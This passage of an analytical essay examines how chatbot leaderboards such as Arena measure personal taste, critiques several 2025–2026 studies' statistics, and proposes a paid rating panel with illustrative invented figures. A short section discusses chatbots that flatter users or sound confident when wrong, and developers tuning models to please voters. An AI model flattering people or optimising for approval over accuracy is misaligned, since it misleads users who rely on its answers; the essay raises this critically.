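The Elo result of 0.43 is within the range that perfect agreement could produce. A few very active users, one with 380 prompts, raise the average to 59, so most of the 115 users probably had fewer votes. Elo ratings also depend on the order of the votes, which adds noise that the calculation leaves out. About 70% of users had an Elo correlation below 0.50, which the paper counts as evidence that tastes diverge. But if the expected correlation is around 0.5, about half of the users would fall below 0.50 even if they all agreed.

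We can't conclude that everyone agreed, either, as the last row of the table shows. Even if private tastes varied as much as the shared differences between models, which would be a lot, the expected correlation would fall only from 0.56 to 0.49. Uncertainty about ties and the number of votes per user affects the expected correlation more than that, so the correlation with the overall ranking is a poor test for private taste, whatever its value.

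### Bradley-Terry on a handful of votes

The Bradley-Terry result is harder to explain, because Elo gave a correlation of 0.43 from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, while Elo smooths them "toward the aggregate". But a personal Elo rating uses only that user's votes, so its agreement with the overall ranking must come from those votes. With few votes, Elo keeps all the models close to 1000, which pulls their ratings towards equality rather than towards the overall order.

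A more likely explanation is that Bradley-Terry scores are unstable when there are few votes. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, has no finite score for a model that has won all its votes, because a higher score always makes those wins more probable. Likewise, it has no finite score for a model that has lost every vote, because a lower score always makes those losses more probable. The software then stops at some very high or very low number that depends on its settings.

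This will happen often in personal rankings. For a user with 25 votes, the average model appears two or three times. If a model appears twice against equally strong opponents, with no ties, it has a 50% chance of either winning both or losing both. A tie prevents the problem because, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Arena counts it as both a win and a loss.

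Suppose Lena chose Alder in eight of its ten votes and Cedar in both of its two. Maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry ranks Cedar first, with an infinite score. Under Elo, if all the opponents have 1000 points, Alder gains nearly 80 points and Cedar gains 31, so Alder ranks first. Elo's ranking is more sensible here because two wins are weak evidence.

Bradley-Terry's reputation for stability comes from fitting it to many people's pooled votes. When Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, Chiang and colleagues reported "significantly more stable ratings", but the site had over 130,000 votes by then. Arena's software also regularizes scores, pulling them towards each other, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a project that fits its ratings the same way. Gârbacea and colleagues started from Arena's public code but describe their fits for individual people as plain maximum likelihood.

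Instability may not fully explain a correlation as low as 0.04. A model that wins all its votes is still more likely to be strong, so even unstable scores should preserve some of the agreement seen in the Elo scores. Some detail of the calculation, such as how the software handled unbeaten models, may also have lowered the correlation. Whatever the cause, the figure is not good evidence about taste.

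### Inferring tastes without knowing who voted

More recent Arena data make personal rankings nearly impossible. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) had no voter identities, so it treated each vote as a separate user. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 votes on English prompts from 2024 and 2025 using random coefficients, a method economists use to study demand for competing products. The method estimates how much tastes vary across the population, but not what any particular person likes.

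In the statistical model, how much a user likes an answer depends on the AI model that wrote it, its accuracy (scored by another language model) and 13 features such as length, tables and links. Each feature has an average weight and a spread around that average. A large spread means some people like the feature much more than others do.

That spread can be estimated even when each vote could come from a different person. The "both are bad" button helps show how. Suppose half of all users love links and the other half hate them just as much. The invented figures below follow from a simple version of the model.

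| Which answers contain links | First answer wins | Second answer wins | "Both are bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Only the first | 47% | 39% | 14% |
| Both | 35% | 35% | 30% |

Only a mixture of tastes fits all three rows. If nobody cared about links, the rows would be the same, but "both are bad" votes roughly double when both answers have links, because people who hate links no longer have an alternative. If everyone disliked links enough to produce the 30%, the answer with links in the second row would lose most of its votes, but it does slightly better than the answer without them.

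Fradkin and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets in which they knew the true spreads. It recovered the larger spreads to within 5% on average. Its estimates of small spreads were unreliable, and it estimated a true spread of zero as 0.32 on average. In the real data, the largest spreads were for links, emoji and tables. For example, the average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but an estimated 42% of users prefer one without.

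These estimates assume that users' tastes are unrelated to the prompts they write, although someone who likes tables may ask more questions that need them. The model also has no term for a user's general standards, so it could count part of the rater effect in "both are bad" votes as a difference in taste.

### What the predicted gains measure

Fradkin and colleagues next used the estimates to predict how much people would gain from answers chosen to suit them. They took 4,916 prompts, each with answers from ten AI models, and simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from the estimated distribution. They compared each way of choosing an answer with always giving Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, since that model had the highest average score. No people voted on the results, so the win rates below are predictions.

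| How the answer is chosen | Predicted win rate | Average gain, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% | 0.25 |
| Best of ten models' answers for this user | 65% | 0.81 |
| Best of ten Gemini answers for this user | 61% | 0.55 |
| One model for each user, whatever the prompt | 55% | 0.24 |
| The same, with tastes learned from 40 votes | 53% | 0.14 |

Knowing the user when choosing among ten generated answers raises the predicted win rate from 54% to 65%. Choosing among ten answers from Gemini alone recovers about two thirds of that gain (0.55 of 0.81 logits). Gemini includes a table in only some of its answers, for example, so a user who likes tables can benefit without switching models. The gain therefore reflects a taste for certain kinds of answer and is only partly a pairing effect between user and model.

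The remaining third isn't a clean measure of pairing effects either. Fradkin and colleagues point out that answers from ten models may vary more than ten answers from one, which gives the user more to choose from. They also had nine models answer each of 497 prompts five times and scored the answers by the average user's tastes. The scores of a model's answers to the same prompt varied by chance about as much as the models differed in how well they handled particular prompts.

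The fourth row of the table comes closest to showing which chatbot suits whom. For 53% of the simulated users, the best single model was not Gemini. But giving every user their own best model produced a win rate of only 55%, presumably because for many of them that model was only slightly better than Gemini. The size of this gain is more useful than the 53% figure for deciding whether to match people to chatbots.

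The most serious limitation, which Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method treats each vote as independent, so the spread of tastes may include changes within one person. Lena may want links when researching a holiday but dislike them when asking for advice about a friend. The model adjusts for the prompt with three summary scores, but any change in taste that those scores miss will look like a difference between people.

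The method can't fully separate the pairing effect in the rating equation from the error term. All the gains from knowing the user are calculated on the assumption that a person's tastes are the same for every prompt. If tastes partly change from vote to vote, the 65% is too high, and 40 past votes would predict the next one less well than the table suggests.

### Asking the same people again

The three-day retest of ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives some idea of how much preferences change. They favoured the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much" better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly" better.

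The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to confirm it. Even if all the comparisons were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 61% to 87% for strong preferences and 41% to 77% for slight ones. The comparisons come from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Both answers in each pair also came from the same AI model, one written with access to the person's stored memories and one without. The retest therefore measures how consistently people judge two fixed texts rather than how consistently they prefer one chatbot to another. Arena's voters see new prompts and new answers almost every time, so their preferences between models should be even less consistent.

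Consistent judgments are evidence of personal taste only if people agree with themselves more than they agree with each other. If one answer contains an obvious mistake, for example, everyone will reject it each time. Self-agreement can't be compared with agreement between people in this study, because the answers drew on each participant's own queries and memories, and nobody else judged them.

### Split halves within users

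A better test is possible with the 2023 votes, because they include voter codes. The evaluator would:

1. Divide each person's votes into an earlier and a later half.
2. Calculate each model's win rate in each half.
3. Subtract the model's average win rate among all other users.
4. Correlate what is left in the two halves.

Without the third step, the halves would correlate at about 0.19 even if everyone had identical tastes, because both would reflect the same differences in quality. After the subtraction, the expected correlation is zero if people have no lasting personal tastes.

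The test could show whether users like Lena have lasting tastes, even though their individual rankings are too noisy to show what each of them likes. Suppose personal tastes typically move a model's win rate by ten percentage points. With about 30 votes in each half, a user's two halves would correlate at only about 0.11, which is too weak to use for advising that user. But the average over 115 users would have a margin of error of about 0.04, so a correlation of 0.11 would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

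Dividing the votes by date is better than dividing them at random, because a random split could put votes from the same sitting in both halves. The analysis should also adjust for the topics each person asks about.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how people react to advertisements in chatbots' answers, repeatedly divided all its votes into random halves and found correlations of 0.975 and 0.966 between them. This shows that the average preferences are reproducible, but not that each participant's preferences are stable, because day-to-day changes in individual preferences would average out over enough votes.

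### Predicting votes that the analysis hasn't seen

If personal taste is real, adding a person's earlier votes to everyone else's should improve predictions of that person's later votes. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted personal rankings from the topics and writing style of each user's prompts. For Elo scores, their predictions had 35% less error than the average ranking, and for Bradley-Terry scores, 12% less. But they chose the settings of their prediction models using the same 18 users on whom they reported the results, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they would be for new users. The models also predicted noisy personal scores rather than users' later votes.

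Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) came closer to the right test in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They asked language models to predict which of two answers a person would choose, with and without examples of that person's earlier choices. The data included 131 users from the same 2023 Arena votes, with a median of only seven votes each. The researchers kept only pairs on which automatic judges disagreed, so taste should matter more than usual.

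| Language model making the prediction | Arena, without earlier choices | Arena, with them | PRISM, without earlier choices | PRISM, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 57.8% |

Each Arena figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the largest model's gain of five points is uncertain. The margins for the PRISM dataset are only a little over one point, so the gain of about three points there is better evidence that people's earlier choices contain useful information. That gain is still modest, and it concerns what people like in an answer, not which model they prefer.

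Some of the gain may also come from showing the language model what human choices look like in general. Giving the model the same number of someone else's earlier choices would test this. If those help as much as Lena's, the gain isn't due to her taste.

*PRISM-X* tested predictions over a much longer period. Kirk and colleagues trained its individual models on ratings the same people had given in 2023, two years before the experiment. When shown one answer from each of the four models, people chose the individually trained model's answer in 31.8% of trials and the answer of the model trained on everyone's ratings in 28.5%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054).

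If the difference is real, some of what people liked in 2023 still mattered to them two years later. But the two models were also trained differently, and no participant tried a model fitted to someone else. People may therefore have preferred the individually trained model because it suited them in particular, or because its training method made it slightly better for everyone.

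## Rebuilding a leaderboard around the three effects

A leaderboard could get better evidence about raters' lasting tastes by paying a small panel to judge the same models more than once, which casual visitors rarely do. The design below is a proposal with invented numbers, though researchers have already tried some of the ideas behind it.

### A paid panel beside the open vote

The leaderboard keeps its open vote, which is cheap to run, covers whatever people want to ask about and can detect small differences between models. Every three months, a panel of 300 people also rates 20 models from 1 to 7 for quality, trust and warmth.

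- Four of the 20 are anchor models and 16 are current chatbots. Each person judges two anchors and four current chatbots, in random order and without seeing their names.
- Each person talks to each of these six models twice, on different days, with new prompts from a large shared pool.
- The sets overlap, so every pair of models has some raters in common. Each current chatbot gets 75 raters and each anchor gets 150.
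- People keep the same two anchors for as long as they stay on the panel. A quarter of the panel leaves every three months, so nobody serves for more than a year.

Keeping the same anchors makes it easy to check whether raters' preferences are stable. Suppose Lena's anchors are two old models, Elm and Fir, which most people rate equally. If she rates Elm a point higher than Fir in January, her April ratings will show whether that preference has lasted. The anchors also reveal changes in the panel's standards, as fixed models did in Arena's votes.

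An anchor is useful only while it remains available. During the essay-grading experiment in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), one provider withdrew a model between the Portuguese and English parts. The safest anchors are models with published weights, which the leaderboard's operators can run themselves. Anchors should also range from weak to strong, because the ratings of a model that everyone rates 1 or 7 can't show much change.

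The choice of reference model can also affect a ranking. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), AI judges compared every model with a single reference model. Across 12 choices of reference model, the rank correlation between the resulting ranking and Arena's varied from 0.43 to 0.54. Using several reference models makes a leaderboard less dependent on any one.

With 75 raters per model, the panel could reliably detect a difference in quality of about a third of a point. The top models will often differ by less than that, so separating them still requires the open vote. If the panel and the open vote disagree strongly about a model, the website's visitors may have unusual tastes or ask unusual questions, or the developer may have tuned the model to please them.

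### Voter codes and privacy

The open vote would be more useful if the leaderboard published a lasting code for each voter. Researchers could then run the split-half test on recent votes. Arena's releases have varied in what they include:

| Votes released | Voter codes | Prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| April 2023 to August 2024 | Yes | No |
| April to July 2025 | No | Yes |

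LMArena (2025), now called Arena, published the most recent of these, a set of 140,000 conversations. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* is based on this dataset.

Releasing voter codes together with prompt text is the most useful option for research, but it also puts voters at the most risk. If one prompt mentions the writer's name or employer, it identifies the author of every other prompt with that code, including any about illness or debt. Codes made from network addresses, like those in the 2024 log that Chen and colleagues used, may also be reversible. Unless the site uses a secret key to make the codes, anyone who knows its method could find the address behind a code by trying all of the roughly four billion older (IPv4) addresses.

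It would be safer to give each voter who agrees a random code and replace it every year. The leaderboard could publish the votes with codes, languages and topic labels, and publish the text separately without codes. It would have to remove exact times from both files, or anyone could match a vote to its text by the time and the pair of models. It would still need to check for rare combinations of language and models.

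The benefit is probably worth this limited risk, but the benefit is smaller than it may seem, because few people vote often enough for personal rankings like those of Gârbacea and colleagues. Codes would therefore supplement the panel rather than replace it. Panel members can also agree to share more, and the leaderboard can pay them for it.

### One model's entry

The entry for Alder might look like this:

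| | Quality | Trust | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (95% interval) | 5.6 (5.4–5.8) | 4.8 (4.6–5.0) | 4.9 (4.6–5.2) |
| Middle 80% of individual opinion | 5.0–6.2 | 4.2–5.4 | 3.8–6.0 |
| Average, ages 18–34 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Average, ages 35–54 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Average, ages 55 and over | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Rater share | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Model share | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Pairing share | 10% | 10% | 35% |
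| Error share | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Stability of pairing effects over three months | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The spread of individual opinion excludes error and differences in generosity, so it is narrower than the spread of the raw ratings. The age results also adjust for how generously each group rates all models. Their margins of error are about 0.3 points for quality and trust and 0.4 for warmth, so only the age difference in warmth is clear. The variance shares and stability figures describe all 20 models together, so they are the same in every model's entry.

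A company choosing one chatbot for customer service would start with average quality, then look at the age group closest to its customers. If most customers are over 55, the relevant warmth score is 4.3. The spread matters too, because a customer who finds the company's chatbot cold can't switch to another. About one person in ten would rate Alder's warmth below 3.8, so a chatbot with a slightly lower average and a narrower spread might be safer.

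The age difference in warmth gives Alder's developer a reason to test another default tone or let users choose one. The trust results are harder to act on. Half of the variation in trust comes from some people trusting all 20 models more than others do, so one user's low rating is weak evidence that something is wrong with Alder.

An individual user can rely on the ranking for quality much more than the one for warmth. Suppose two models' averages are one standard deviation apart, which is 0.9 points for quality and 0.4 for warmth. The total variance is 2 squared points for both ratings. If pairing effects are normally distributed, and ignoring error, about 8% of people would rate the lower-ranked model higher for quality, and about 35% would for warmth. Lena should therefore try several of the models that rank well for quality before choosing one for its warmth.

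Many people already test models this way. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 AI users, nearly all of them technical. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. Lena's test would be more reliable if she hid the models' names and repeated it on another day.

Itzhak and colleagues also automated such tests by rewriting coding problems for four invented users and asking AI judges to choose answers from each user's point of view. When the invented user was a beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B rose from 3% to 77%. Rewriting the problems without personalizing them raised it only to 6%. Changing the task and the criteria can evidently reverse an AI judge's preference, but no real beginners took part, and both competing models were among the judges.

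### One ranking or several

The variance shares suggest what to publish:

| What the panel finds | What the leaderboard should do |
|---|---|
| A large model share | Publish one ranking |
| A large pairing share that lasts | Publish several rankings |
| A large rater share | Correct for the raters' severity or recruit other raters |
| A large error share | Collect more conversations before publishing close ranks |

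The shares depend on which models are in the set, so no fixed percentage counts as large. Converting them into rating points makes their size easier to judge. With perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes, giving each person their own best model out of the 20, instead of giving everyone the top model, would raise ratings by about 0.2 points for quality, 0.3 for trust and 0.9 for warmth. In this example, one ranking is enough for quality and probably for trust, but warmth justifies several.

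These gains are upper limits, since nobody knows people's tastes perfectly and some preferences will change. Several rankings help only if people can tell which one applies to them. Age might work for warmth if the pattern in Alder's entry holds for other models. If tastes aren't related to anything people know about themselves, the leaderboard could offer a short blind test instead.

Each person judges only six of the 20 models, so if the rater share is large, the analysis has to adjust for each rater's generosity, for example with the Rasch model that Cong and colleagues used. This adjustment can't help if the whole panel is more trusting than the public. In that case, the ranking may still be right, but the average trust scores will be too high, and only recruiting different people will fix that.

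### Small portfolios of rankings

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (May 2026) proposes replacing the single ranking with a small "portfolio" of rankings. It fitted 389 Bradley-Terry rankings to Arena votes from 2025. One used all the votes, and the others used groups of votes defined by language, language family, task type or a combination of these. Some groups had as few as 50 votes.

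A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winning model at least a chosen probability of winning. A simple algorithm first picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. With a required probability of 65%, five rankings covered more than 96% of the 89,193 decisive votes, while the single global ranking covered 21%. The five came from votes on Thai prompts, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian questions that needed specialist knowledge.

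The 96% is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicted it. A portfolio of just two rankings, one the exact reverse of the other and both with wide gaps between models, would cover every vote even if the voters chose at random. Whichever model won, one of the two rankings would have predicted it.

Rankings based on very few votes have the same advantage, because their scores tend to be extreme and to differ from one ranking to another. The paper also measured coverage on the same votes it used to fit the rankings. High coverage therefore doesn't show that there are five kinds of voter.

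For a fairer test, researchers could choose the ranking for each vote in advance, for example by the language of the prompt, and then predict votes left out of the fitting. Rankings by language might well pass this test, since a chatbot can be excellent in English and poor in Thai. That would be a good reason to publish a Thai ranking, although the difference could reflect the quality of the chatbot's Thai rather than the tastes of Thai speakers.

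In June 2026, Haghtalab and colleagues proposed a single ranking that represents every sizeable group. The simpler of their two methods builds the ranking one model at a time. At each step, it finds users who don't yet have a model they like near the top and adds a model that suits many of them. In simulations based on Arena data, this ranking passed their test of representation at every length, unlike the Bradley-Terry ranking.

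The method needs several comparisons from each person and has to choose each pair based on earlier answers. Arena's voters each cast too few votes for this, but a paid panel could supply enough. The method also assumes that a user who prefers one model to another always will, so it can mistake a passing preference for a lasting one.

### Leaderboards weighted by the user

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) presents another approach, a leaderboard that lets users decide which prompts matter. It sorts the prompts from about 135,000 Arena votes into 400 narrow topics, grouped into 53 categories and eight broad areas. Users select the topics they need, give some extra weight and see a new ranking. They can also open the original prompts to check what a category contains.

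About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, so the standard ranking gives these subjects a large weight even for readers who don't care about them. Most category rankings were similar to the overall ranking, but the rank correlation fell to 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Three Claude models were in the top five for that category, though none was in the overall top 20. Minimax-m1 was first in mathematics but 19th overall.

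Some of this variation must be noise, since an average category has only about 70 decisive votes per model. The result for minimax-m1 is less likely to be noise, because the model won 138 mathematics votes and lost 30.

Ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI models used the interface to choose a model for a particular job. Several removed topics that had looked relevant until they read the prompts. One ignored a model's 100% win rate because it came from very few votes. The study shows that practitioners can use such a tool sensibly, but it didn't test whether they chose better models as a result. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organization's biases.

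This kind of leaderboard adjusts for topic but not for taste. If Lena selects personal advice, she gets a ranking based on what other people liked when they asked for personal advice. That could help her a great deal if models have different strengths, but she may not like the same manner of response as those people. A leaderboard with a panel could let her choose her topics first and then a ranking from people whose tastes resemble hers.

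### Cost and tired raters

Each panel member has 12 conversations every three months, which take about three hours in total. At the pay rate assumed for the smaller study, the panel would cost £8,100 a quarter, before recruitment and platform fees. That is small relative to Arena's revenue but large for many academic groups. Each extra chatbot would add about £340 a quarter, so the panel could cover the most widely used models and leave the rest to the open vote.

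Three hours spread over several days shouldn't exhaust many people, but regular raters may become careless or start to judge like professionals. The leaderboard's operators can check for carelessness by comparing the error variance at the start and end of a session. Replacing a quarter of the panel every three months also helps, because newcomers and experienced members judge the same anchors, which will reveal any difference in their standards.

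### Flattery and style

People may give high ratings to a chatbot that flatters them or writes confidently, even when it is wrong. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 mathematics prompts from Arena that had a definite answer. In 23% of them, only one model was right, and voters chose the correct answer in only 74% of those cases. Two AI models judged which answers were correct, and the analysis kept only cases where they agreed, so the exact figure is uncertain. When both answers were correct, voters still chose a winner 56% of the time.

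Matching people to models could make this worse. The gains that Fradkin and colleagues predicted from matching depend partly on tastes in links, emoji and tables, which have little to do with whether an answer is right. Someone who likes being agreed with would be matched with a more agreeable chatbot and rate it higher.

The leaderboard should therefore measure accuracy separately, using questions with known answers, and match people only with models that score well. This won't catch bad advice on questions with no definite answer, so for those the panel could ask people a week later whether they followed the advice and how it turned out. A model that gets high ratings on the day but low ones a week later probably pleases people more than it helps them.

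### AI judges instead of people

AI judges are cheap and don't get tired, but they also have large rater effects. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, from October 2026, tested this on 189 recorded interviews. It combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 AI raters. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in symptom scores, while lasting differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5%.

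Two raters could rank people about equally well and still make very different decisions. Two randomly chosen raters that met a common standard of accuracy disagreed in 40% of cases on whether a person should screen positive. Resetting each rater's threshold using 40 people with known questionnaire scores raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement to 20%. The remaining disagreement was mostly about which people to flag, which a new threshold can't fix.

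These models were all fairly small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and no clinicians rated the same interviews. Larger models might do better, but size doesn't seem to remove the problem. Sunkavalli had 12 models, including several commercial ones from Anthropic and Amazon, grade 977 Brazilian student essays three times each.

| Source of variance | Depression ratings | Essay grades |
|---|---|---|
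| AI rater | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Person or essay judged | 10.5% | 56.7% |
| Pairing of the two | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| Everything else | 51.4% | 12.3% |

The essays had the largest effect on scores here, but the harshest and most lenient models still differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. On a set of English essays, two trained human graders differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the AI models differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times larger for the models.

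Updating an AI judge can also change its standards. One new version of Claude Sonnet graded the same essays 133 points lower than the previous version did. A leaderboard that uses AI judges would need anchors for them too. Regrading 20 fixed essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied.

A more basic reason not to replace the panel with AI judges is that measuring pairing effects between people and chatbots requires ratings from people. An AI judge may predict which chatbot most people prefer, but its high rating of Alder is no evidence that Lena likes Alder. AI judges are better suited to sorting prompts by topic and checking factual answers.

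### Developers who target groups

Publishing results by group gives developers more scores to aim for. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites private testing of many model variants on Arena and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. With group results, a developer could tune a model to persuade people over 55.

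Adding groups also increases the number of models that come first in a group by chance. With 20 equally good models and ten groups, each model has about a 40% chance of coming first in at least one group, and its developer could advertise that result. The leaderboard's operators should fix the list of groups in advance, show an uncertainty interval for every group score, and publish group rankings only where the pairing share is large and persists over time.

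Aiming a chatbot at one group can help that group. If older people find most chatbots cold, a developer who makes one they like has helped them. The risk is that a chatbot impresses them for 15 minutes and serves them badly afterwards. To detect this, the leaderboard's operators could pay some panel members to use one model for a month and then rate it again.
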